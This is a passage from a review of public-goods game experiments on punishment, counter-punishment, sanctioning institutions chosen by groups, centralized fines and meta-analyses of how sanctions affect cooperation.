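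Suleiman and Samid also ran an experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some played in fixed groups, and others never met the same person twice. If people punished contributors to get back at those who had punished them earlier, those who never met the same person twice should have punished contributors less. They did not do so significantly less, and the punishment a person received in one round did not significantly affect how much they punished contributors in the next round in either condition. Suleiman and Samid suggest that people may instead be enforcing a norm that others should give about as much as they do, which would lead them to punish anyone who gives much more or much less. Angry people may also have punished whoever they met next, though the lack of a significant effect from one round to the next counts against this.

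Low contributors may also punish others because they expect to be punished themselves. In the standard game, everyone punishes at the same time, so a low contributor who wants to retaliate in the same round cannot wait to see who punished them and has to guess. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) tested a game in which punishment could continue over many stages, and found no evidence that players in the first stage punished people who had contributed more than they had. They conclude that much of the antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments is preemptive retaliation. This could also explain why antisocial punishment occurs among strangers, since a low contributor can expect punishment from them as well.

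Herrmann and colleagues consider other possible motives, namely dislike of people who make others look selfish, suspicion of generosity and a desire to get ahead. The 16-city experiment cannot separate them, because it gave people no chance to respond openly to a particular punisher.

### Letting the punished strike back

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game. After the usual punishment, members learned who had punished them and by how much, and could pay to punish only those people in return. The round then ended. Members received new identification numbers every round, so nobody could continue a feud with a particular person in the next round.

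People who contributed became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without any punishment. An early version of the study, Nikiforakis (2004), reports on a smaller sample of strangers. In their last round, they contributed an average of 3.1 tokens when both punishment and counter-punishment were possible and 1.8 tokens when neither was. The average was 9.3 in a control session without counter-punishment, but only 12 people took part.

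In the early version, strangers retaliated against about a quarter of the punishments they received. More than half of those who retaliated assigned as many points as they had received, and 13 percent assigned more. Even this amount of retaliation makes punishment much more expensive. Suppose that at a ratio of 3:1, one punishment in four brings an equal number of points in return:

| For each punishment point | Without retaliation | With retaliation one time in four |
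|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the punisher | 1 token | 1.75 tokens |
| Tokens taken from the target per token it costs the punisher | 3 | 1.7 |
| Expected loss to the group | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Extra contributions needed to break even | 6.7 tokens | 8.3 tokens |

Retaliation in effect makes 3:1 punishment weaker than 2:1 punishment, the ratio at which contributions in Nikiforakis and Normann's groups only stayed level. People who dislike being attacked, or who overestimate the risk, would punish even less than the higher expected cost implies.

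A second chance to punish could also help cooperation. Members could punish anyone who had let a free rider off, which would reduce the second-order free-rider problem, or anyone who had punished a contributor. In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) compared these effects with the effect of revenge. Their 120 students in Rennes played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with six groups in each of five conditions. The conditions differed in what members learned after the first chance to punish and in how many more chances followed.

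| Condition | What members learned | Further chances to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No second chance to punish | None |
| Revenge only | Who had punished them | One |
| No revenge | Who had punished the other members | One |
| Full information | Who had punished whom | One |
| Six stages | Who had punished whom | Four |

People took revenge when they knew who had punished them, which lowered contributions. They also punished members who had failed to punish others. This raised contributions, but not enough to offset the effect of revenge, so a second chance to punish reduced both contributions and earnings when members had full information.

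The six-stage condition, which gave groups five chances to punish in every round, had the worst results. These groups contributed and earned significantly less than groups with one chance to punish, and they earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

These results partly answer Sigmund's remark, also from 2007, that experiments had found no punishment of people who fail to punish. Such punishment does occur, but here it was too weak to offset the harm from revenge. Denant-Boemont and colleagues also describe an experiment by Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman in which a second round of punishment raised contributions and earnings. Group members could see whether others had tended to punish high or low contributors, but not whom they had punished, so they could not take revenge. They mostly punished people who had punished high contributors.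 But they also gave more punishment to people who had punished free riders than to people who had not, so they did little to encourage the punishment of free riders.

### Thirty rounds with open punishment

In Gächter, Renner and Sefton's 50-round game, punishment eventually raised earnings, but players could not identify who had punished them. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether a longer game would also help groups whose members could retaliate. In this experiment, 120 students in Melbourne played 30 rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each of three conditions.

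Some groups could not punish, while others could punish anonymously once per round, at a 3:1 ratio. In the remaining groups, members kept the same identification number throughout and saw who had punished whom. Each time someone punished, another punishment stage followed, as long as members still had enough money. Members could therefore retaliate immediately, respond to retaliation, or wait for a later round.

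| Average per member per round | No punishment | Anonymous punishment | Open punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, rounds 1–15 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Contribution, rounds 16–30 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Points assigned, rounds 1–15 | – | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Points assigned, rounds 16–30 | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Net earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Net earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

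Over all 30 rounds, contributions were similar in the two punishment conditions, averaging 13.5 tokens when punishment was anonymous and 12.6 when it was open. But anonymous punishment became much rarer in the second half, and groups in that condition then earned 5 tokens more per member than groups that could not punish. When punishment was open, members kept punishing one another, and their earnings showed no significant upward trend.

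Feuds in two of the ten groups with open punishment accounted for much of this continued punishment, which peaked in rounds 20 to 23. In the last five rounds, the open-punishment groups earned about 3 tokens more than groups without punishment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their earnings in the second half also did not differ significantly from those of groups with anonymous punishment. The experiment is better evidence that retaliation makes the gains from punishment unreliable than that it eliminates them. A typical group may avoid a feud, but the few that have one can lose enough to offset much of what the others gain.

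Contributions held up in this experiment but collapsed in Nikiforakis's, and the reason is unclear. In Nikiforakis's experiment, the person who had been punished always had the last word, whereas here the original punisher or anyone else could respond to retaliation. Members here also had fixed identities and could build reputations. The chance to respond is probably not enough to sustain contributions, because Denant-Boemont and colleagues' six-stage groups had it too and did badly. Those groups received new identities every round, which fits the idea that lasting identities help. The experiments also differed in length and in the price of punishment.

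An experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) provides some further support for this idea. Group members had fixed identities and could punish and counter-punish. The researchers compared contributions with those in earlier experiments without counter-punishment and did not find that counter-punishment lowered cooperation. Communication mattered more, raising contributions and earnings whether or not people could counter-punish.

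### What teams said about striking back

Researchers usually have to infer people's reasons for retaliating from their choices. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, had some participants discuss their decisions. They recruited 336 students at the University of York for 15 rounds of the standard game, in fixed groups of four players. The players in a group were either all individuals or all teams of three. Teams chatted for one minute before every decision, then each member entered a choice, and the middle one became the team's decision.

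Half of the groups could punish at a ratio of 3:1, and those punished could then strike back once at the people or teams responsible. Punishment raised contributions modestly for both individuals and teams, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the results for earnings were similar. Teams did not punish or strike back significantly less than individuals, although they often act more selfishly in other experiments and so might have been expected to waste less money on punishment.

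The table shows average losses. Kamei and Tabero separate punishment of members who gave less than the group average from all other punishment, which they call antisocial.

| Average loss, in points | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| From punishment, below-average contributors | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| From punishment, everyone else | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| From counter-punishment, those who punished below-average contributors | 1.9 | 1.7 |
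| From counter-punishment, those who punished anyone else | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Most of the initial punishment fell on low contributors, but those who punished them received about as much punishment in return as those who punished anyone else. The difference went in opposite directions for individuals and teams, and was not significant at the 5 percent level for either. Retaliation therefore discouraged useful punishment as well as harmful punishment. If people had accepted punishment they deserved, punishers of free riders should have faced much less retaliation.

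To find out why teams punished, two people independently read all the chats and marked each one with motives from a prepared list. Kamei and Tabero kept only the motives on which the two readers agreed reasonably well, and tested which of these predicted the teams' decisions. Teams punished more when they talked about another team's below-average contribution or expressed emotions such as anger. They punished less when they were satisfied with what the others had given. The only motive that predicted counter-punishment was an emotional reaction to the team that had punished them.

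In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, Kamei and Tabero concluded that emotion "exclusively" drives counter-punishment. They dropped that word in a revision a few weeks later. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because a strategic reason is harder to recognize in a one-minute chat than an angry remark, and the analysis left out any motive that the people reading the chats could not identify consistently.

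Anger can also serve a team's interests without the team planning it, because it makes a free rider's threat of reprisal as believable as a contributor's threat of punishment. If the group stays together, contributors who have suffered one costly reprisal have a reason not to punish the next free rider.

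## Experiments in which groups choose or delegate the sanctions

A contributor who fears reprisals may still be willing to support pool punishment, in which a fund or authority imposes the fines.

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested a punishment fund in Japan in 1986, six years before Ostrom and colleagues published their experiment with fines. Members of four-person groups could give money to a common project and pay into the fund. The more they paid into the fund, the more the lowest contributor lost. People gave more to the project when the fund could impose large fines. Those who scored low on a measure of trust in others gave less to the project than trusting people did when there was no fund, but paid more into the fund when there was one.

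Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four Americans and obtained the same main results. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese had, and cooperated more when there was no fund. The two nationalities did not differ in how much they paid into the fund, although Yamagishi had predicted they would.

### What a fund changes

A fund makes revenge harder because a fined member has no individual punisher to retaliate against. It does not by itself solve the second-order free-rider problem, since each member would still prefer that others pay for the fines, but it makes this free riding visible. Under peer punishment, when everyone contributes, nobody can tell who would punish and who would not. With a fund, members choose whether to pay before anyone has misbehaved, so the fund can fine those who don't.

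The drawback of a punishment fund is that members must pay into it every round, whereas peer punishers spend nothing once free riding stops. In the standard game, four full contributors who each pay 2 tokens per round into a fund earn 30 tokens each instead of 32, even if the fund never fines anyone.

*Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* compared two orders in which a fund that is short of money can fine people. When the fund first fined members who had not contributed to the project, too few people supported the fund and it ran out of money. When it first fined members who had not supported the fund, nearly everyone paid into it, and enough money remained to fine those who had not contributed to the project. In a second experiment, the fund had ample resources, and groups cooperated under either order.

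### Peer punishment against a fund

In Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, eight groups of five people could use both peer and pool punishment. In each round, players could stay out of the project and collect a guaranteed 40 cents, or join it and contribute either 50 cents or nothing. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the money among everyone who had joined.

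Before learning what the others had contributed, a player could pay 50 cents toward a "police", which took €1 from each free rider for every player who had paid. After learning the contributions, a player could also spend 50 cents per free rider to take €1 directly from each. For the first ten rounds of the main game, only free riders faced fines. For the last 15 rounds, players who contributed but did not pay for punishment faced the same fines.

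The change barely affected contributions, which were already high, but it greatly changed how people punished. In the last ten rounds, a majority of each group paid for the police 87.5 percent of the time, on average, and peer punishment almost disappeared. In other groups that had only the police, few people paid for them until non-payers faced fines.

The payoffs show why people kept paying. If all five members support the police, one who stops saves 50 cents and loses €4. The same payoffs show how much the arrangement costs:

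| What all five members do | Earnings per member per round |
|---|---|
| Join but contribute nothing | €0.00 |
| Stay out | €0.40 |
| Contribute and pay for the police | €0.55 |
| Contribute without paying for the police | €1.05 |

A player who withholds 50 cents gains only 19 cents, so a €1 fine, paid for by a single member, would deter free riding. The other four payments add no useful deterrence. In the groups that had only the police, fining non-payers raised contributions but reduced earnings by about a third. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police expensive to test whether people would settle on a stable arrangement even when another was more profitable. Their results therefore don't show that funds are wasteful in general.

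In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14. In each of 50 rounds, each student chose to join a game without punishment, one with peer punishment or one with a punishment fund, or to stay out. Each unit a player contributed became three, shared among the other players in the same game. If everyone contributed, each player gained 2 units with peer punishment but only 1.5 with the fund, because supporting the fund cost half a unit.

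In nine groups, the fund fined only those who had not contributed to the project. In the other nine, it also fined those who had not paid into the fund.

| | Fund fines free riders only | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fund, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the fund, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
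| Decisions to contribute, all games and rounds | 49% | 88% |

When the fund fined only free riders, students who joined its game paid for punishment in 54 of 1,149 decisions. When it also fined those who didn't pay for punishment, almost everyone who joined paid. Students learned after each round what every choice had earned, and 71 percent of those who changed their behavior switched to a choice that had just earned more.

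The fund produced higher contributions than peer punishment but not higher earnings. In the groups where the fund fined non-payers, people earned an average of 4.46 units per round in the fund's game and 4.49 in the game with peer punishment. Zhang and colleagues' experiment also did not allow retaliation, the punishment of contributors or corruption. Excluding the first two favors peer punishment and excluding corruption favors the fund, so earnings may differ more where these problems occur.

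### Choosing a group by moving

Students in Vienna chose between kinds of punishment, but people may prefer to avoid punishment altogether. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk 2007) describes an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006. The 84 participants played 30 rounds in populations of 12. At the start of each round, each person joined a group with sanctions or a group without them, then played a public-goods game with everyone who had made the same choice.

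Everyone received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to the project, and another 20 afterward. In the group with sanctions, members could spend the second 20 on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the recipient, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. If nobody punished, a person earned 40 tokens when nobody contributed and 52 when everybody contributed fully.

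| | First round, with sanctions | First round, without | Last round, with sanctions | Last round, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 37% | 63% | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 12.7 | 7.3 | 19.4 | 0 |

In the first round, members of the group with sanctions earned 38.1 tokens, compared with 44.4 in the other group. Without punishment, their contributions would have brought them about 47.6 tokens, so sanctions cost them more than 9 tokens each. About 13 percent of all participants joined this group in the first round, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished low contributors. From the fifth round onward, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group, and more people moved to the group with sanctions.

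Participants chose which group to play in, and the group with sanctions clearly attracted cooperators at first, but most people also changed their behavior when they moved. People raised their contributions in about 80 percent of moves into the group with sanctions, and in 27 percent they went from giving nothing to giving all 20 tokens. They lowered their contributions in 71 percent of moves in the other direction.

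Many newcomers also started punishing as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by leaving that to others. Gürerk interprets this as conformity to the group's habits. By the last ten rounds there was little left to punish, so high contributors who punished earned 98.7 percent as much as those who did not.

In a further experiment, participants chose between a group without sanctions and a group that allowed only punishment or only rewards. Punishment alone worked as well as punishment and rewards together. With rewards alone, cooperation began fairly high and then declined. In another version, participants first saw results from earlier players. They were less reluctant to join the group with punishment, reached full cooperation sooner and wasted less money on punishing. Part of the initial resistance therefore seems to come from not knowing how the game will develop.

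The original experiment had only seven populations of 12 people, and its main comparisons could reach such clear significance only if all seven differed in the same direction. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, using the original software and instructions. The table shows results from the last round, and its final column estimates what sanctions cost each member by comparing actual earnings with what the contributions alone would have produced.

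| Laboratory | Chose sanctions | Contribution with / without sanctions | Earnings with / without sanctions | Cost of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 | 1.8 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 | 1.9 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 | 0.7 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 | 5.0 |
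| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 | 1.6 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 | 6.0 |

Before collecting the data, Lo Iacono and colleagues set minimum standards for the share of people choosing sanctions and for the differences in contributions and earnings. Five laboratories met all of them. In Warsaw and Oxford, contributions were far higher with sanctions, but the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. Members there were still losing 5 or 6 tokens each to sanctions after 29 rounds.

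The replication makes it very likely that most Europeans who play this game end up choosing sanctions and contributing more under them. It is weaker evidence about total earnings, because the standards covered only the last round and left out the costly early ones.

### Voting on the rules

Unlike moving to another group, which lets a person leave free riders behind, a vote binds everyone, including those who opposed the rule. In *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?*, Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010) let groups vote on whether to add rewards, punishment or neither to the standard four-player game. Members paid a small fee to vote, and those who abstained had to accept the result. Other groups played under the same rules without voting. Each group stayed together for ten rounds.

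The sanctions were weak. A member could spend one token on each other member to change that person's earnings by one token in some groups and three in others. Even at 3:1, a free rider punished by all three other members lost only 9 tokens, less than the 12 gained by keeping everything.

At 3:1, groups almost always voted for rewards. At 1:1, they usually preferred the game without rewards or punishment. They rarely voted for punishment, although it sustained contributions more effectively than rewards did. One possible explanation is that mutual rewards at 3:1 could earn each member 6 tokens per round in this game, while mutual rewards at 1:1 produced no net gain.

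This aversion to punishment seems to conflict with the movement toward sanctions in Gürerk's experiment, but those participants could see the group with sanctions prosper and choose again every round, and their punishments were three times as strong as their rewards. Sutter and colleagues also describe an experiment by Anabela Botelho and colleagues in which people played the game with and without punishment, mostly among strangers, and then chose the rules for one final round with much higher stakes. Participants chose punishment in almost none of the sessions. They had earned less with punishment, and a single round would have given them no time to recover its costs.

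Groups are more willing to allow punishment if they can limit it. Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2009) had groups vote on whether members could punish people who gave less than the average, more than the average or about the average. No group ever allowed punishment of high contributors. Most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, and groups with this rule had high contributions and earnings. Majority voting thus prevented the antisocial punishment that had been so costly in some of Herrmann and colleagues' 16 cities. However, the result does not show that voting changed anyone's wishes, because members who wanted to punish high contributors could not do so.

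People also seem to want limits on who can decide to punish. Torsten Decker and colleagues had group members bid for the procedure they preferred, and members offered more for a rule requiring unanimous agreement than for one requiring a simple majority. According to the 2019 review *Punishment*, several experiments found that punishment promotes cooperation better when group members decide on it together. Many laboratory studies don't report how many people punished the same free rider, so some of the success attributed to punishment by individuals may depend on apparent agreement among the punishers.

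Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2014) had fixed groups of five vote on formal sanctions, informal sanctions and no sanctions, choosing between two of these at a time. Formal sanctions were automatic fines for withholding tokens, and a group that adopted them paid a fixed cost. Informal sanctions were ordinary peer punishment. Each group played 24 rounds and voted at set points.

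Standard theory predicts that selfish members will vote for formal sanctions whenever the fines deter free riding and the extra contributions are worth more than the fixed cost. It also predicts that they will never choose peer punishment, since nobody would use it. Groups responded to the cost of formal sanctions, but they chose peer punishment surprisingly often and used it successfully. They could not carry on the long feuds that made peer punishment expensive in other experiments.

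### The effect of having chosen

A group that votes for a rule may cooperate more than a group that has the same rule imposed on it, even though both face the same incentives. Cooperative groups may be more likely to vote for the rule. Voting may also affect people directly, because they feel committed to a decision they took part in or because they infer from the result that others intend to cooperate.

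Sutter and colleagues found higher contributions in groups that had voted on their rules than in groups that had the same rules imposed on them. They conclude that the right to participate promotes cooperation. But the groups that voted for rewards were not randomly selected, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. People played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. Afterward, a computer randomly determined whether the votes would count. If they did not, it also selected the rule at random. Everyone learned whether the rule came from the vote or the computer.

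The researchers could therefore compare people who had cast the same vote and now faced the same rule:

| How the person voted | Where the fine came from | What the comparison holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | The group's vote | The person's own preference and the rule |
| For the fine | The computer | The person's own preference and the rule |

People who had voted for the fine cooperated more when the group had adopted it than when the computer had imposed it. Differences in their own preferences cannot explain this, but the design leaves open why the vote mattered. Members can infer from a majority vote for the fine that most others support it, which they cannot infer from a computer's random decision. Conditional cooperators could respond to this information even if they did not care about having had a say.

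Letting groups choose their rules does not always help. Markussen and colleagues found that adopting a rule by vote improved the results of peer punishment and of formal fines too small to deter free riding. In both cases, cooperation depends on members' goodwill. A vote can add less when fines are large enough to make contributing profitable. David Kingsley and Thomas Brown reported in 2016 that letting groups choose their rules did not raise contributions in their experiment.

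Some groups may do worse when they can choose. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, used people's behavior in an earlier public-goods game to form groups of only cooperative or only uncooperative people. Both kinds of group played under a system of contribution rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When the researchers imposed a fixed system with high punishments, both kinds generally obeyed rules that demanded large contributions. When members voted on how to develop the system, uncooperative groups failed to reach high contributions. Voting helps only if enough members support a rule that works, and groups of free riders, who would gain most from such a rule, seem least likely to support one.

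### Giving the power to one person

Groups can also leave punishment to a single member. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), group members could transfer their power to punish to others. Groups sustained cooperation when transfers were possible, but failed to overcome free riding when everyone kept an equal share of the power. Contributors who did not punish, known as second-order free riders, gave their power to members who were willing to punish on the group's behalf, and so helped make punishment effective without carrying it out.

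Gürerk and colleagues let team leaders choose between rewarding and punishing their teammates. Almost all leaders began with rewards, and their teams initially did better than those whose leaders could punish. Cooperation later broke down completely under rewards but remained high under punishment, and most leaders eventually switched to punishment. They made the same switch as the people who moved between groups, even though a leader, unlike an ordinary member, can direct all the rewards.

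Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) tested whether the way a person gets the power to punish affects how much others contribute. They ran a public-goods game with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. Some groups elected a single monitor who could punish low contributors, while others had one chosen by lottery. Farmers contributed more when there was a monitor, and the increase was larger when the monitor was elected.

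Baldassarri and Grossman attribute the difference in results between elected and randomly chosen monitors to legitimacy, meaning that members accept the monitor's right to punish. The farmers knew one another from their cooperatives and could vote based on what they knew about each candidate. This makes the experiment more realistic than an election among anonymous students, but it also means that elections may have selected a different kind of person. The comparison therefore does not by itself separate the effect of the monitor's authority from the effect of the monitor's personal qualities.

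### Likely fines and large fines

Once a group has an authority, it must decide how closely to watch people and how heavily to fine them. A selfish person who is indifferent to risk responds only to the expected fine, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine. Watching people costs money, while raising a fine often costs little, so large fines with rare inspections seem best, but this works only if real people respond to the expected fine and not to its two parts separately.

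*Asymmetric Roles of Different Punishments under Centralized Sanctions* (2024) varied the size and regularity of fines among 160 students in China, who played 30 rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four. A computer fined anyone who gave less than the group average, taking either one or three tokens for each token of shortfall. Some groups faced these fines in every round and others only in random rounds.

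| Fine per token below the average | Contribution, fines every round | Contribution, fines at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 tokens | 18.2 | 15.1 |

Without fines, students gave an average of 8.5 tokens. All four systems raised contributions, but irregular fines raised them less. Irregular fines also took less money on average, so the smaller increase could be due to either the lower chance of a fine or the lower expected loss.

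The smaller fine should have had little effect when it came at random. Someone who gives one token less than three equal contributors falls 0.75 tokens below the group average, since their own contribution is part of that average. Withholding that token gains them 0.6 tokens, so a fine at the lower rate deters a selfish person only if it comes in more than 80 percent of rounds. At the higher rate, 27 percent is enough. Students may have contributed because they learned from the fines what others expected, not just because free riding was unprofitable.

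Students who faced fines contributed more but took home an average of 24.53 yuan, slightly less than the 25.07 yuan that students without fines received. Nobody had to pay to impose the fines, so what below-average contributors lost in fines apparently offset the whole gain from higher contributions.

*Deterrence or Punishment?* (August 2026) reported an experiment that held the expected punishment constant while varying the chance of detection and the size of the fine. Separate groups of participants faced a low chance of a high fine, a medium chance of a medium fine, a high chance of a low fine, or no punishment. In the standard game, for example, a 37.5% chance of a 40-token fine, a 50% chance of a 30-token fine and a 75% chance of a 20-token fine all have an expected value of 15 tokens, which exceeds the 12-token gain from free riding.

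All three systems increased cooperation, and the one with a medium chance of being fined and a medium fine increased it most. This contradicts the idea that people respond only to the expected fine. It also does not fit a simple dislike of risk, which would make rare, heavy fines the best deterrent, or a tendency to ignore unlikely events, which would favor frequent, light ones. People might partly disregard both small chances of detection and small fines. The best combination would then depend on the particular chances and amounts, so these results do not show that medium values work best in general.

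Punishment worked mainly by deterring people, and paying a fine mattered less. Fehr and Gächter's participants also raised their contributions before anyone had punished them. An authority may therefore gain more from making its fines credible at the start than from collecting many later.

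## Meta-analyses and the large experiment of 2026

Some groups that could punish ended up richer than groups that could not, and others ended up much poorer. Most of these experiments compared only a few dozen groups, and they differed from one another in several ways at once. Researchers have tried to overcome these limits by combining many experiments in meta-analyses and, more recently, running one very large experiment that varied many features of the game together.

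A meta-analysis converts results to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average depends much less on luck than any single result does, and the spread around it indicates how much the effect varies. Explaining that variation is harder because nobody assigned the experiments' features at random. If punishment works better in Swiss experiments than in American ones, the reason may be the country, the number of rounds or the way each laboratory recruits people. The average may also be too high if researchers publish the experiments in which sanctions worked and not those in which they failed.

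### Pooled effects on contributions

Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, collected 187 results from 76 papers, 154 on punishment and 33 on reward. They included prisoner's dilemmas and shared-resource games as well as public-goods games, and fines imposed by the experimenter as well as peer punishment. Every result compared people who faced a sanction with people who did not. To put the results on one scale, they used a standard measure of effect size:

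*d* = (average cooperation with the sanction − average cooperation without it) ÷ standard deviation

Punishment had an average effect on cooperation of 0.70 standard deviations, and reward had an average effect of 0.51. The standard deviation measures how much cooperation typically varies around the average.

If contributions followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.70 would mean that the average person in a game with punishment gives more than 76 percent of people do in a game without it. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, groups gave 7.1 tokens more with 2:1 punishment than without it. Balliet and colleagues convert this difference to an effect of 1.09, so one standard deviation was about 6.5 tokens. With that standard deviation, the average effect of punishment is about 4.6 tokens out of 20, and the average effect of reward is about 3.3.

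The difference between punishment and reward is not statistically significant. It nearly disappears in repeated games, where the effect is 0.87 for punishment and 0.81 for reward. Both effects are much smaller in games played once, at 0.32 for punishment and 0.16 for reward, and the reward estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The evidence on rewards is limited in general, and the published list of 33 results includes two small ones twice.

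Results varied widely around these averages. Judging from the spread that Balliet and colleagues report, about nine in ten punishment experiments would have a true effect between −0.2 and 1.6. In a new experiment, punishment would therefore probably raise contributions, but it could plausibly have no effect.

It is unclear how much unpublished failures distort the average. Balliet and colleagues obtained 37 unpublished results and applied a correction that adds hypothetical studies where the pattern of results has gaps. This raised the effect of punishment to 0.81, as if some strong results were missing. But another test in the same paper showed that smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, which usually suggests that small experiments with weak results are missing. When two of the three researchers later applied the same correction to a narrower set of experiments, the average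 fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The corrected figures correspond to between 4 and 5 extra tokens, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

All these figures concern contributions. Neither Balliet and colleagues' meta-analysis nor the two that followed it pooled net earnings.

### Comparing one experiment with another

Balliet and colleagues also looked for features that go with stronger effects:

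| Experiments compared | Average effect of punishment |
|---|---|
| Same group throughout / new group every round | 1.02 / 0.37 |
| Real money / hypothetical money | 0.75 / 0.31 |
| Punishing costs money / punishing is free | 0.78 / 0.52 |
| Group members punish / an authority punishes | 0.78 / 0.55 |
| Ratio of 1:1 / ratio of 4:1 | 0.87 / 0.90 |

The advantage of fixed groups agrees with Fehr and Gächter's direct comparison of partners and strangers, so it is probably real.

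The result on cost is more doubtful. Balliet and colleagues predicted that sanctions would work better when they cost the sender something, because paying for a sanction suggests that the sender cares about the group. The results fit this prediction, especially for rewards, which had an effect of 0.97 when they were costly and 0.32 when they were free. But most of the costly sanctions came from group members and most of the free ones from an authority or the experimenter, so the effects of cost and source are hard to separate. When Balliet and colleagues analysed several features together, cost still made a difference but the source of the sanction did not.

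Some of their classifications are also questionable. The meta-analysis lists punishment as free in the experiments by Sefton and colleagues and by Walker and Halloran, but participants in both gave up tokens to punish. The effects in these experiments were small, so reclassifying them as costly punishment would narrow the gap.

Pooling results can hide the influence of the ratio. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, which varied only the ratio, the effect rose from 0.50 at 1:1 to 2.24 at 4:1. The pooled averages show no such increase, but they include only five results at 1:1 and four at 4:1, from laboratories that differed in many other ways. The controlled experiment is therefore better evidence of how the ratio matters in fixed groups of four.

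### Trust in 18 societies

Punishment raised contributions strongly in some countries and not at all in others. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) tested whether trust explains the difference. They included only public-goods games that followed Fehr and Gächter's procedure, which left 83 results from 7,361 people in 18 societies.

Punishment could plausibly work better either where trust is low or where it is high. Where people distrust one another, they may contribute only under threat, so punishment should make the most difference. This fits Yamagishi's finding that less trusting participants gave less without a punishment fund but paid more into one when it was available. Where people trust one another, however, they may count on others to punish free riders, and someone who is punished may feel guilty instead of angry.

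The results support the second argument. Balliet and Van Lange measured trust with an international survey question about whether most people can be trusted. Punishment raised contributions more in the more trusting societies, even after they controlled for group size, the number of rounds and whether groups stayed together. This also held when they added national wealth, democracy and several other characteristics in turn.

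The evidence is limited because the 7,361 participants represent only 18 levels of trust. Twelve of the societies contributed one result each, and ten of those results come from Herrmann and colleagues' 16 cities, so the comparison is largely not independent of that study. The main analysis treated 69 results as separate observations, but across the 18 national averages that Balliet and Van Lange published, the simple correlation between trust and the effect of punishment works out at about 0.41, which is not quite significant at the 5 percent level.

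Some countries are clear exceptions. Saudi Arabia has the third-highest trust score in the sample, but punishment did not raise contributions there. Denmark's score is twice Germany's, yet the effects in the two countries are almost identical, at 1.12 and 1.14. Trusting societies also tend to be richer and more equal, and 18 countries are too few to reliably separate the effects of trust, wealth and equality.

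The 2011 meta-analysis found the strongest effect in Australia, but it counted three sets of experiments by Nikiforakis and his coauthors as Australian. Balliet and Van Lange list them as British, which would leave only one Australian result, from Herrmann and colleagues' 40 students in Melbourne.

### Six decades of cooperation experiments

Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, compared 2,340 average cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games, covering 229,528 people over six decades. They also pooled experiments that changed only one feature. Of the nine features they studied, sanctions and communication raised cooperation the most.

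The first comparison suggests that sanctions and communication increase cooperation about equally. The estimates in the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* imply that people who would otherwise cooperate half of the time would cooperate about 61 percent of the time with sanctions and 63 percent with communication. These estimates compare different studies, so part of the increase could be due to other differences between them.

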